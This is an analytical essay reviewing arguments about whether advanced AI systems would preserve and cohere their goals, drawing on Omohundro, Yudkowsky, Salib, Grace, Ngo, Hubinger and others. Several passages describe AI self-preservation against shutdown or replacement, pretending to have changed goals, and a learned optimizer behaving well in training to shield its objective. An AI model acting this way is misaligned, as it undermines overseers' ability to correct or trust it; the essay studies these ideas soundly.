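Miller and colleagues describe a villain who has a device for reading utility functions and threatens to destroy everything an agent values unless it changes its utility function. The agent can't satisfy him by keeping its values and acting as if it had changed them, because the device would detect the pretence. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI will usually have a reason to change its goals only if it cares how others treat it and those others can see at least part of its utility function.

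They also describe a paperclip maximizer whose programmers are considering switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but it knows it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. It could pretend to have changed, but it would probably get caught. So it actually changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' wishes. Suppose that with its old goal it has a 10% chance of being left on and would then make 1,000 paperclips, for an expected 100. If the new goals raise that chance to 90% and it would then make 600, it expects 540.

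Eventually the AI in the story becomes powerful enough to do whatever it likes. It doesn't return to its old goal, because by its new standard that would be terrible. It searches its own code for any hidden mechanism its former self might have planted to change it back. The AI had changed its goals because that was the best choice by its original ones, and the new goals are just as stable as the old ones were.

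Researchers disagree about how often an AI would have reason to change its goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, describes such situations as few, rare and artificial, though some of its examples sound fairly ordinary for this literature. An AI that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and one that has lost a war might avoid destruction by accepting new goals that keep some of its old ones. Miller and colleagues think the frequency depends on the AI's surroundings. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not need to please anybody. One with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes, and one in extreme competition with its equals might give up nearly all of its original goals.

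If they are right, an AI that nobody can threaten is more likely to preserve its goals than one that people can still switch off. The weaker AI may have reason to accept new goals, provided that people can tell whether it has really changed its goals or is only pretending.

### Whether an agent can trust its successor

An agent that wants to keep its goals still has to work out which successors would share them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves of building an agent much like itself, which approves of building another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The simplest such agent has a precisely stated goal and takes an action only when it can prove that the action will achieve the goal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a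 related design, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its code once it proves that the rewrite increases its expected utility.

Call the agent's goal G and its system of axioms T. The agent performs an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b achieves G. It is considering a successor with the same goal, the same axioms and the same rule. The successor is useful mainly because it will deal with situations that the parent hasn't worked through, so the parent can't check all its actions in advance. It needs a general argument:

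1. If the successor performs b, then there is a proof in T that b achieves G.
2. If there is a proof in T that b achieves G, then b achieves G.
3. Therefore anything the successor does achieves G.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It also has to prove the second step in T, which it can't do in general, even though it already relies on T for every decision it makes.

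The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any system of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and that a computer program could list. Write □S for "T proves S". Löb showed that if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. The proof goes as follows:

1. Assume that T proves □S → S. Using Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves, take a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → S.
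2. If T proves L, then it proves □L → S. It also proves □L, because it can verify its own proofs, so it proves S. This reasoning can be carried out inside T, which means that T proves □L → □S.
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → S.
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves S.

Now let S be "b achieves G". If the parent can prove in T that a proof of S would be reliable, then T already proves S. To show that such proofs are reliable for every action the successor might take, T would have to prove that all of those actions achieve G, including the disastrous ones. The parent can therefore approve only actions whose success it can prove directly. An agent that leaves its code alone has the same problem, because its future self is also a successor whose decisions it can't check in advance.

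A parent can get around this by using stronger axioms than its child. If it uses T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, it can trust a child that uses T. But the child can't trust a grandchild that uses T, so it has to give the grandchild weaker axioms. An agent that starts with ten such layers of axioms can have ten generations of descendants, each mathematically weaker than the one before, whereas self-improvement was supposed to make each generation stronger.

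Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed technical ways to avoid the decline. One uses an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove the next one reliable. Another, called parametric polymorphism, gives every generation the same axioms, which include an unspecified number. Roughly, this number represents how many levels of trust remain, and each agent accepts its successor's proofs with the number reduced by one. They thought these methods only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

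They also extended the approach to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. For environments involving chance, they had what they called a very crude extension, and they left open which basic decision rule a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should use.

That gap matters because any realistic AI would act on probabilities. It could accept a successor that was merely very likely to share its goals, just as people rely on their own future reasoning without proving that it is sound. But an AI that plans to rewrite itself many times needs to be very confident in each rewrite. If each one has an independent 99% chance of preserving its goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. The AI also needs a justified way to estimate that 99%, which is difficult if its successor can think of things the AI can't.

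The Löbian obstacle shows that the most straightforward mathematical model of an agent preserving its goals doesn't work, but it doesn't show that a self-modifying AI would lose its goals or refuse to change. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model avoids the problem because it can choose optimally among policies, however hard that would be to compute. An agent built in practice would have to rely on an incomplete understanding of what it was building.

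### An AI that cannot pass on its goals

The legal scholar Peter Salib uses this difficulty to object to the early arguments. Omohundro thought that almost any capable AI would want to improve itself and to keep its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib argues that an AI that can't improve itself without endangering its goals has good reason to stay as it is, because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten the original AI just as it would threaten people.

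He imagines a paperclip-making AI, AI1, that is considering building a more capable one, AI2. If AI1's goal refers only to the paperclips that AI1 makes, an exact copy of that goal would make AI2 care only about the paperclips that AI2 makes. AI1 would then have created a competitor more capable than itself.

AI1 could try to avoid this by training AI2 on the same objective function, so that both earn credit for the same paperclips. Salib replies that a trained system may come to value something that only correlated with success in training. For example, AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into paperclips, while AI2 might discover that casting them is more efficient and learn to value that. AI2 would make more paperclips than AI1, but AI1 would consider it a failure for wasting metal on casting.

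To give AI2 its own goals, AI1 would first need to find them among the billions of numbers that make up its network. Human researchers have not solved that problem, and Salib sees no reason why it would be much easier for the AI. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent had trouble trusting its successor even though both had the same goal and could state it exactly. AI1 has a more basic problem, since it can't read its own goals from its network.

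According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. If it can align the improved version before it recognizes the risk, it never has a reason to pause. If it recognizes the risk first, it waits until it can improve itself safely. If it can improve itself first and then recognizes the risk, it starts improving itself but stops partway.

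Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. Recognizing the risk seems to be part of solving alignment, and he argues that recognizing it takes only some of the understanding needed for self-improvement. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

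His objection relies on goal preservation as a premise. It challenges the assumption that an AI that preserves its goals will also improve itself. Omohundro had left some room for this objection by saying that systems would "deliberate quite carefully before self-modifying." Arbital had also allowed for an agent that wants stable preferences but avoids changing itself because it has no safe way to do so.

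Much of the best reply to Salib comes from applying the original comparison to his own case. The risk of losing its goals gives an AI a reason not to improve itself, but it has to weigh that risk against what will happen if it stays the same. Suppose an improved version has a 30% chance of sharing AI1's goals. If it shares them, it achieves 100 units of what AI1 values, and otherwise it achieves none. The expected value of improving is then 30 units. If AI1 expects to achieve 50 units by staying as it is, it should not improve itself. But if it expects its developers to replace it soon and would achieve only 10 units before then, it should.

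The AI may also have safer improvements available. Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that trains a new network or retrains itself. He concedes that better hardware would be a relatively low-risk way to become more capable, but thinks people would be more likely to notice it and that running much faster might itself produce new priorities. An AI could also write better tools or find a faster way to do the same calculations, the kind of harmless change that Everitt and colleagues' result permits. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* similarly predicts that an AI will prefer gradual changes unless it is under threat, because radical changes could bring larger gains but carry a greater risk of losing alignment.

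Salib gives a good reason to doubt that an AI would improve itself as far and as fast as it could. He doesn't show that most AIs would avoid self-improvement altogether, since that depends on how well they could do without it and which methods they have.

Competition could also push AIs into improvements that each of them would prefer to avoid, as it may already do with people. Salib answers that findings in algorithmic game theory suggest AIs could cooperate more easily than humans to prevent such a race. But an agreement among AIs would not bind their developers, who could go on training more capable systems. Salib also accepts that people might create a dangerous superintelligence without help from AIs.

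## How the argument moved from the AI to the process that builds it

Salib accepts that people can create a superintelligence without help from AIs. Such a system may never have rewritten itself, in which case any consistency in its goals would have to come from its developers' methods. Some early writers deliberately left the learning methods of their time out of their arguments.

In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of MIRI used an advanced AI's "goal system" to mean that of a future design with a utility function over states of the world. They excluded the reinforcement learners of the day, "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward." Such an agent might take control of its own reward signal. It also might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.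 In another footnote, they mentioned an argument that reinforcement learners can't have goals about states of the world at all.

Their point about hardware assumes that an AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself. If developers can improve it instead, an agent with no model of itself could still become very capable. Muehlhauser and Helm also assumed that the agent wants reward. Like Salib's paperclip makers, a trained agent might instead want something that only accompanied reward. Later writers discussed this possibility under the name "learned optimizers", meaning trained models that themselves search for actions that serve some objective.

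### Omohundro's shapers

Also in 2012, Omohundro described the making of intelligent systems in a way that covers both self-improvement and training. He started from the fact that full rationality takes far too much computation. A straightforward calculation of the best action takes a number of steps that grows like N × S^N × A^N, where N is the number of moments to plan for, S the number of possible sensations at each moment, and A the number of possible actions. If all three are ten, that is 10²¹ steps. Real machines therefore have to approximate full rationality. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) calls systems that do this as well as their computing resources allow "rationally shaped".

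The definition involves a shaper and a machine. The shaper has a utility function U and a set of beliefs P about how the world will respond to actions. The machine is always in some internal state x. It has a rule T for moving to a new state when it receives a sensation, and a rule A for the action it takes in each state. The shaper chooses both rules from a class C of machines with limited computing power, and picks the pair that maximizes

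Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N given A(x₁), …, A(x_N))

where the sum runs over every possible sequence of sensations. In words, the shaper takes each machine in the class and considers everything that might happen if that machine followed its rules. It multiplies the value of each course of events by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the machine with the highest total.

This is the usual formula for expected utility, with a machine in place of an act. U is the shaper's utility function, and the formula doesn't give the machine one of its own. One of Omohundro's examples is a machine on a short track, with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right. The best machine for this world always moves left. It needs no senses, memory or preference for the left end, and it would keep moving left if somebody swapped the ends.

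Omohundro's shapers include evolution, which shapes organisms to survive and replicate; economies, which shape corporations to make profits; and researchers, who shape AI systems to behave as the researchers want. A self-improving AI is also a shaper, because it shapes its own later versions. His main argument in 2007, which was about self-repair, becomes the special case in which the shaper is part of what it shapes.

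As computing power becomes cheaper, the best machine changes from one that always does the same thing to one that reacts, then one that learns, then one that plans, and eventually one that redesigns itself. But a shaper may have reason to stop at a simpler machine. Suppose a machine that only reacts produces 80 units of value and uses computing worth 5 units, while a machine that plans produces 90 and uses computing worth 20. The shaper gains 75 units from the first and 70 from the second, so it builds the first. Omohundro used this reasoning to explain why insects survive alongside mammals.

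The definition is an idealization because it assumes a fully rational shaper that finds the best machine in the class. Evolution has no beliefs, and a training procedure may produce a machine that is good but not the best. Omohundro remarked that an effective shaper can be simpler than what it shapes, but we can't tell from the formula how close a simple shaper will get to the best machine.

### Consistency for the designers' benefit

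Omohundro's 2013 post applies the idea to engineers. He asks the reader to imagine designing the control system for Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence. A goal like preventing harm from incoming missiles isn't precise enough, because interceptions sometimes fail and each one uses two $50,000 interceptors. Many incoming missiles cost a few hundred dollars and are so inaccurate that they may land in a field. The system therefore has to weigh the expected harm from each missile against the expected cost of stopping it.

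Suppose a missile defense system uses $100,000 worth of interceptors to stop a missile that would do $60,000 of expected damage to a warehouse, then declines to use $100,000 worth to stop one that would do $150,000 of expected damage to a factory. The same interceptors would have prevented $90,000 more damage if used on the second missile. The people who depend on the system care about that loss, even if the system itself cares about nothing. Omohundro concludes that for important tasks designers will be "strongly motivated to build self-consistent systems", and so to build systems that maximize expected utility.

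The driver who circled San Francisco Bay had to notice the mistake without help. During training, engineers can find such mistakes, so the machine doesn't need a model of itself or access to its own code. The engineers can also look for flaws that no enemy has exploited yet. In 2007 Omohundro had presented that kind of foresight as the great advantage of a machine that could rewrite itself.

However, the engineers only need the system to be consistent within its task. It can trade interceptors against damage at a constant rate without any preference about whether it is still running next year. Omohundro goes further and expects weaker systems to gain resources and improve themselves until they can act on their motivations. The abstract of a related paper, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013), claims both that designers will want approximately rational systems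 and that rational systems have universal drives towards self-protection and acquiring resources. The missile example supports the first claim. The second follows only if the machine has long-term goals of its own, and the example shows only that its designers have some.

Omohundro had not given up on self-repair either. In his 2012 account, self-improving machines still remove any irrationality that someone might one day exploit.

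### Yudkowsky's two pressures

*Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) explicitly combines the two mechanisms. It gives two reasons to expect strong, general optimization pressure on an agent powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives. The practical ways of producing powerful agents tend to involve that pressure, and a powerful agent would also apply it to itself.

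Either reason would be enough on its own, so an AI is an exception only if neither applies. Their example is an AI that someone makes by running known algorithms with a lot of computing power, and then somehow prevents from modifying itself or building other agents. They think stopping a powerful agent from optimizing itself would be harder than producing one without much optimization in the first place.

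Yudkowsky connects optimization to coherence on a companion page, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. If an agent keeps paying for taxi rides in a circle, it may notice the waste and change, or its programmers may notice and change it. A reinforcement learner would get more reward for stopping, and a fitness test would give a higher score to a version that stopped. Nobody has to know what coherence is in any of these cases, as long as something registers the particular loss.

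As with the machine that runs in circles unseen, Yudkowsky claims only that such agents will look coherent to people. Suppose B is a lemma that makes a theorem A much easier to prove. An agent that considers A alone might give it a probability of 30%, then give "A and B" a probability of 40%, because thinking about B suggests a proof. These probabilities are inconsistent, since A can't be less likely than "A and B". He argues that people won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence in advance, because if we can easily work out that the agent will make a damaging mistake, so can the agent.

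He also points to a loophole, since a kind of pressure might be strong enough to produce an advanced agent yet certain to miss a particular form of incoherence. The agent would keep that flaw if its own self-improvement missed it too. He therefore advises developers not to let a safety plan depend on an advanced AI being coherent unless they have further safeguards.

According to readers who quoted the original pages, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability to the claim that an agent powerful enough to matter will have been under strong, general optimization pressure, and 85% to the claim that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. If the second figure applies to the agents described in the first claim, the probability that a powerful agent will have been under this pressure and will appear coherent is about 64%. One reader could not tell whether the remaining 15% on the second claim allowed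 for a mistake in the argument or for kinds of agent that would be exceptions to it.

It is also unclear what counts as optimized. One commenter would have given the first claim a probability above 95%, since nobody finds a powerful agent by chance. The commenter then noticed that the exception fails on this reading, because known algorithms are often highly optimized already, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network.

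The ambiguity matters for modern AI because a large neural network that can't modify itself could be read as either the exception or a standard case of the rule. Developers train it by applying a lot of computing power to a known algorithm, gradient descent, which suggests that it is the exception. But gradient descent also puts a great deal of pressure on the network, as the rule requires. If the network is a standard case, its coherence depends on which flaws lower its score in training.

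### The case for risk in 2022

Coherence plays a smaller part in the case for AI risk that Grace sets out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She lists three reasons people give for expecting superhuman AI systems to be goal-directed. The first is that goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for example economically. The second is that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody is trying to make them. The third is that coherence arguments may imply that systems with some goal-directedness will become more goal-directed. The first two reasons concern the people and methods that produce an AI, while the third assumes that the AI already has some goal-directedness.

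Grace summarizes this case to find its gaps. One gap is that the three reasons may not be about the same property. A system that maximizes a utility function would benefit from controlling anything that could help it, which for many utility functions means nearly everything. A customer who wants a tidy house needs much less coherence than that. Grace imagines a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy the house reliably without looking for surprising new ways to do so. Nothing would push it to become more coherent, because none of its reflexes would lead it to think about itself.

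Grace argues that buyers might even prefer such a machine. If utility maximizers do terrible things whenever someone specifies their goals slightly wrong, that is a reason not to buy one. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Omohundro's missile engineers wanted their system to be as close to rational as possible, but Grace argues that developers would often stop short of that. She guessed in 2022 that training methods then produced something more like the robot with reflexes, though she said she didn't really know and that the systems of the time weren't the concern.

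Grace also doubts that an agent can reliably make itself coherent by fixing its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, but it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, so it is as incoherent as before. Grace suspects that changes like this are less common than changes that help.

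Grace had already acknowledged in 2021 that the push towards goal-directedness might be weak. She now adds that we can't tell whether it is strong enough to cause a disaster without knowing how goal-directed a system has to be to pose a danger.

### Why writers came to rely on training

The rest of the case for AI risk was changing too. In 2019, Tom Adamczewski, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the arguments and found that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a central early statement of the case, relied on a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities. Without a jump, it is hard to see how one system could overpower all the others, or why people couldn't fix its goals by trial and error. Paul Christiano and Grace had since argued that AIs with the wrong goals could push human values aside gradually. Other writers worried about misuse or war, which don't depend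 on the AI's goals.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, made a similar complaint in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He doubted that a single system would make the massive jumps in capability that the classic arguments often involve, and he thought many of the newer arguments amounted to a couple of recent blog posts. Adamczewski and Garfinkel were mainly concerned with such jumps, not with coherence. Their reviews are good evidence that the case for risk had changed, but only indirect evidence about why people relied less on self-modification to explain how an AI would become coherent.

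There is a plausible link, though. Many writers expected a jump in ability because an AI would repeatedly rewrite itself, and Omohundro expected the same rewriting to repair its preferences. Someone who expects people to build capable AI gradually, by training it, can explain its abilities without the rewriting but needs another explanation for its goals.

Garfinkel also argued that to predict a technology, we should look at what the process that produces it tends to select, because counting possible designs can be badly misleading. If a plane has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, only one of about 10³⁰ arrangements has them all closed, yet engineers choose that one. Garfinkel was discussing the claim that most possible goals would make an AI dangerous, but the share of possible minds that are coherent is an equally poor guide to whether training will produce a coherent one.

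In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the researcher Richard Ngo distinguished six arguments. The first, on which he thought Yudkowsky and Bostrom had founded the field, was that a superintelligent AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility because doing otherwise is irrational. In the comments, he gave a newcomer's impressions of how the field had changed over the previous decade. People worried more about whether an AI would adopt the goals its developers intended, and about systems built with existing methods. They talked less about recursive self-improvement and more about the effects of scaling up hardware. They had also criticized coherence arguments.

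One possible cause of this shift is the success of machine learning. A commenter on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* thought progress in narrow AI had made it easier to believe that people could build every component of a superintelligence themselves. If taking over the world requires five cognitive modules instead of five hundred, nobody has to assume that the AI will build the ones people can't. This explanation fits the later texts well but is weaker for the idea's first appearance, because Omohundro had already listed evolution and researchers as shapers in 2012, when his examples of the latest AI were Siri, Wolfram Alpha and IBM's Watson.

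The argument may also have moved partly because fewer people believed in a sudden takeoff. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an edition of the Alignment Newsletter, summarizes conversations with four researchers, including its author, who found sudden jumps relatively unlikely and the traditional arguments relatively unconvincing. But it was about researchers who expected AI safety to turn out well by default, so it doesn't show how common their view was.

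The replies to Shah's twitching robot show the effect of criticism most clearly. One commenter tried to rescue Yudkowsky's argument by changing what counts as an outcome. Under the new definition, two histories of the world would be different outcomes only if some optimization process in our world was likely to favor one over the other. No process is likely to favor one random sequence of twitches over another, so histories that differ only in that sequence count as the same outcome. A utility function then can't give its top score to one sequence alone, and Shah's trick no longer works.

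This defence of coherence arguments makes coherence informative again, but only by adding facts about which processes exist and what they select for. Another participant replied that anyone who argues from such facts gets little further help from coherence. That may go slightly too far, since coherence arguments can still help identify which behaviour a process will select against as wasteful.

The process that builds an AI may also select for incoherence. Peter Eckersley suggested that an AI could handle moral uncertainty by assigning each decision at random to one of several subagents, each representing a different moral theory. Developers might want this if they knew of no acceptable way to reconcile the theories. But one subagent could use its turn to rewrite the whole system in its own favour, and self-modification would then undo the incoherence the developers had chosen.

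### A change of mind or a change of emphasis

Ngo was uneasy about the number of arguments he had found. He wrote that if a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, that is a warning sign of motivated reasoning. He also gave an innocent explanation, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have worried that a government would use them deliberately, or that they would go off by accident, start an unexpectedly large chain reaction, or destabilize politics, and the variety of these worries would not have made the weapons any safer.

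A commenter who had taken part in the early discussions thought the warning was unfair to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from the start, though nobody had written them up as clearly or emphasized them as much. For example, some people had long worried that competition among many AIs might make a bad outcome unavoidable.

Ngo apologized if the warning had seemed to target early advocates, and offered three explanations for the changes. New people might have entered the field because of the old arguments, disagreed with them, and developed others. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis might have changed, because people had misunderstood the original arguments or the proponents had overemphasized some of their beliefs. He thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI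 safety. The commenter replied that both would happen to some extent in any field, however important. Ngo answered that he had found more changes than he expected, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

He later saw several of his six arguments, including the one about maximizers, as parts of a single argument about humans becoming the second most intelligent species. Joe Carlsmith also sees continuity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he grants that the arguments have shifted in some places, but says that for him and various others the basic thrust "has been pretty constant". That thrust is that advanced AI agents would be very powerful, and might have incentives to disempower people if their objectives were problematic. He doesn't think the argument depends on a sudden takeoff.

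On coherence, the dated texts mostly support the commenter's view of the early writers. Omohundro discussed competition in 2007 and designers in 2013, and he kept self-repair in his argument throughout. Yudkowsky treated the two kinds of pressure as alternatives in 2015. Ngo better fits his own first explanation, since he was a newcomer who disagreed with the original argument and looked for others.

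Carlsmith's basic argument doesn't specify how an AI would come to have consistent goals. A writer who shifts emphasis from the AI removing its own inconsistencies to training removing them relies on different premises, even without changing any belief. The argument then depends on which inconsistencies training penalizes, rather than on whether the AI can find and remove them itself.

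## Coherence from gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Omohundro noticed that outside pressure acts on an agent only in situations that actually occur. The formulas developers use for training show how far that pressure extends, and what else is needed for a trained system to be coherent in all other situations.

### What one training step changes

Write θ for the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, and L(θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on the training examples. Gradient descent repeats one step:

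θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and α sets the size of the step. If a parameter doesn't affect the loss on the examples in use, its entry in the gradient is zero and the step doesn't change that parameter.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right answers, so the formula has to work from what the system tried. The system's policy π gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The simplest policy-gradient method uses this step:

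θ ← θ + α(R − b)∇log π(a given s)

R is the reward that followed the action, and b is a baseline such as the average reward so far. The step makes the action more likely if R is greater than b and less likely if R is smaller.

Suppose a single parameter z controls whether a system accepts a certain trade, and the chance of accepting is 1/(1 + e^−z). The system starts at z = 0, where the chance is 0.5. It accepts and receives a reward of 1. With a baseline b = 0 and a learning rate α = 1, z rises by one minus the chance of accepting, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The chance of accepting the next time is 0.62.

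Nothing in either formula measures whether the system's choices fit together. Inconsistency matters only if it changes the loss or the reward.

In long tasks, a system that undoes its own work often earns less reward. Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 if it manages, within twelve moves, to have done ten more steps than it has undone. A system that never undoes a step always succeeds. If each move has a 10% chance of undoing a step, the system succeeds 66% of the time, and if the chance is 25%, it succeeds 16% of the time.

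The procedure applies the same R − b to every move in an attempt without needing to identify the bad ones, so a successful attempt reinforces any undoing it contains. But for the system that undoes one move in ten, a successful attempt contains at most one such move, while a failed attempt contains at least two. Over many attempts, the penalties outweigh the reinforcement, and undoing becomes rarer.

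Longer tasks penalize smaller lapses. If the limit stays at 1.2 moves per step, a system that undoes one move in ten gains 0.8 steps per move on average but needs 0.83 to finish within the limit. Luck often makes up the difference over ten steps but almost never over ten thousand. So developers who train systems on long tasks have good reason to expect them to stop working against themselves, even if the systems know nothing about themselves.

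The penalty applies only to waste within the task, as measured by the reward. Undoing a step isn't always waste. For example, a programmer who removes a change that broke the program is closer to finishing.

### The trade that training never offers

The agent in the money pump preferred B to A, C to B, and A to C. Suppose developers reward such an agent for trading A for B and B for C, and never offer it A in exchange for C.

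Suppose first that each trade has its own parameter. The parameter for trading C for A starts at 2, so the chance of making that trade is 0.88. The other two trades don't depend on this parameter, so its entry in every gradient is zero. After a million rewarded trades, the chance is still 0.88. If training has left the other two chances at 0.88 as well, an agent offered all three trades in turn completes the circle about 68% of the time.

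Now let the agent give each item one score, so that the chance of trading X for Y depends on the gap between their scores:

P(trade X for Y) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of Y − score of X))

Suppose the scores start at 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the chance of trading C for A is again 0.88. Rewarding the trade of A for B raises B's score and lowers A's, and rewarding the trade of B for C raises C's score and lowers B's. Once training has put B's score 2 above A's and C's score 2 above B's, the scores are −1 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. A's score is then 4 below C's, so the chance of trading C for A has fallen to about 0.02.

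| Trade | One parameter per trade | One score per item |
|---|---|---|
| A for B (rewarded) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B for C (rewarded) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| C for A (never offered) | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The two agents received rewards for the same trades and now make them equally often. The second agent's structure makes it coherent on the third trade, because it gives each option a single score and preferences based on such scores can't be circular. The reward influenced that trade only through the scores.

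That structure also determines the second agent's preference between A and C, which nobody checked. If the developers' customers prefer A to C, that agent is wrong about what they want, but its own preferences are still consistent.

A large neural network lies somewhere between these two agents. It uses many of the same parameters for different choices, so training on one trade usually affects others. But it can also learn exceptions that depend on the wording of the offer, what it already holds or what happened earlier, so its gaps need not add up. Some developers also shrink every parameter slightly at each training step, which would eventually pull the first agent's chance of trading C for A towards 0.5, weakening the preference without reversing it. Researchers therefore have to measure how far coherence spreads in a real network, and they have begun to do so.

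### Why training might produce an optimizer

An agent that gives each item a single score compares all its options by a common standard. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons why training might produce a far more capable system of that kind. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer by this definition, because it doesn't search for anything, even though people optimized its shape to keep water in.

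Their first reason is that search copes well with variety, because it can work out what to do in the case at hand, whereas a learned rule has to be good in advance for every case it covers. Their second is that search is compact. Suppose a robot has to get from any of 100 rooms to any other. A list of routes needs 9,900 entries, but a map of the doors and a short procedure for finding routes cover all of them, and the procedure still works after someone locks a door. If training favours simple solutions, or the model has too few parameters to store the rules, training may produce a model that searches.

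Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons why training might not produce an optimizer. Search uses computation every time the system acts, so penalizing slow systems discourages it. A narrow task may need only a few rules. They didn't claim to know how often training would produce an optimizer.

When it does, the optimizer's objective may not be the one its developers trained it on, because training acts on behaviour and different objectives can lead to the same behaviour. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. In training, sweeping leaves the floor clean, so the robot scores well. If it later finds a way to scatter the dust, it will do so and sweep again.

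That robot keeps undoing its own work until someone stops it, but it is perfectly coherent because, like Grace's traveller to Paris, it loses nothing by its own standard. Rewarding it for clean floors at the end of the day would have discouraged this, but only if it had been able to scatter dust during training.

A learned optimizer would act coherently in situations far beyond those the reward covered, for the same reason that a system with a single score would. This doesn't guarantee what goal it would pursue. If it understood its training, it might even behave well to protect its objective from change, which combines this argument with the older one about goal preservation.

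### What selection theorems could establish

Hubinger and colleagues offered considerations but no proofs. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* proposed a research programme to look for proofs. A selection theorem would show what kind of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or a market tends to produce across a broad class of environments.

The coherence theorems show that any strategy without a certain form is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy is better. As Wentworth points out, they don't directly concern selection. But all else equal, one would expect a selection process to favor the better strategy.

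Training can leave a dominated strategy in place for several reasons. The agent with one parameter per trade follows a dominated strategy, since it could refuse to trade C for A and save its money. Training doesn't correct this because the situation in which refusing would do better never comes up. In other cases, the better strategy may take more computation, or training may not reach it through small changes because the intermediate strategies do worse.

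Even if a process removed every dominated strategy, it might not produce agents with a single utility function. Wentworth describes a result about agents with internal state, such as a memory of earlier offers. Their goals take the form of Pareto optimality over several utility functions, meaning no other strategy would do better by one function without doing worse by another. The machine that wanted to win at both chess and checkers is one such agent.

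### Capable agents and world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proves that an agent capable of a wide enough range of tasks must have learned how its environment works. The theorem is close to Wentworth's programme, but it starts from what an agent can do rather than from the process that made it.

In their model, the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. An agent is competent to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least (1 − δ) times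 the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that taking a certain action in one state leads to another. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect to depth 51, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.1. At depth 5,001 it is at most 0.01. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate at depth 51, the error is still at most 0.14. For a rare event with P of 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, which is twice the probability, so the agent may have learned very little about such events.

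In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose an action works with probability 0.3 and the agent will try it ten times. Before it starts, it must open one of two doors. If it opens the left door, it succeeds if the action works at most k times, and if it opens the right door, it succeeds if the action works more than k times. When k is 2, the right door gives it a 62% chance of success and the left door 38%. When k is 3, the left door gives it 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches from the right door to the left as k goes from 2 to 3, and an observer can infer from this that the probability is about 0.3.

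Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for competent agents. The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, which Richens and colleagues prove can choose perfectly without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

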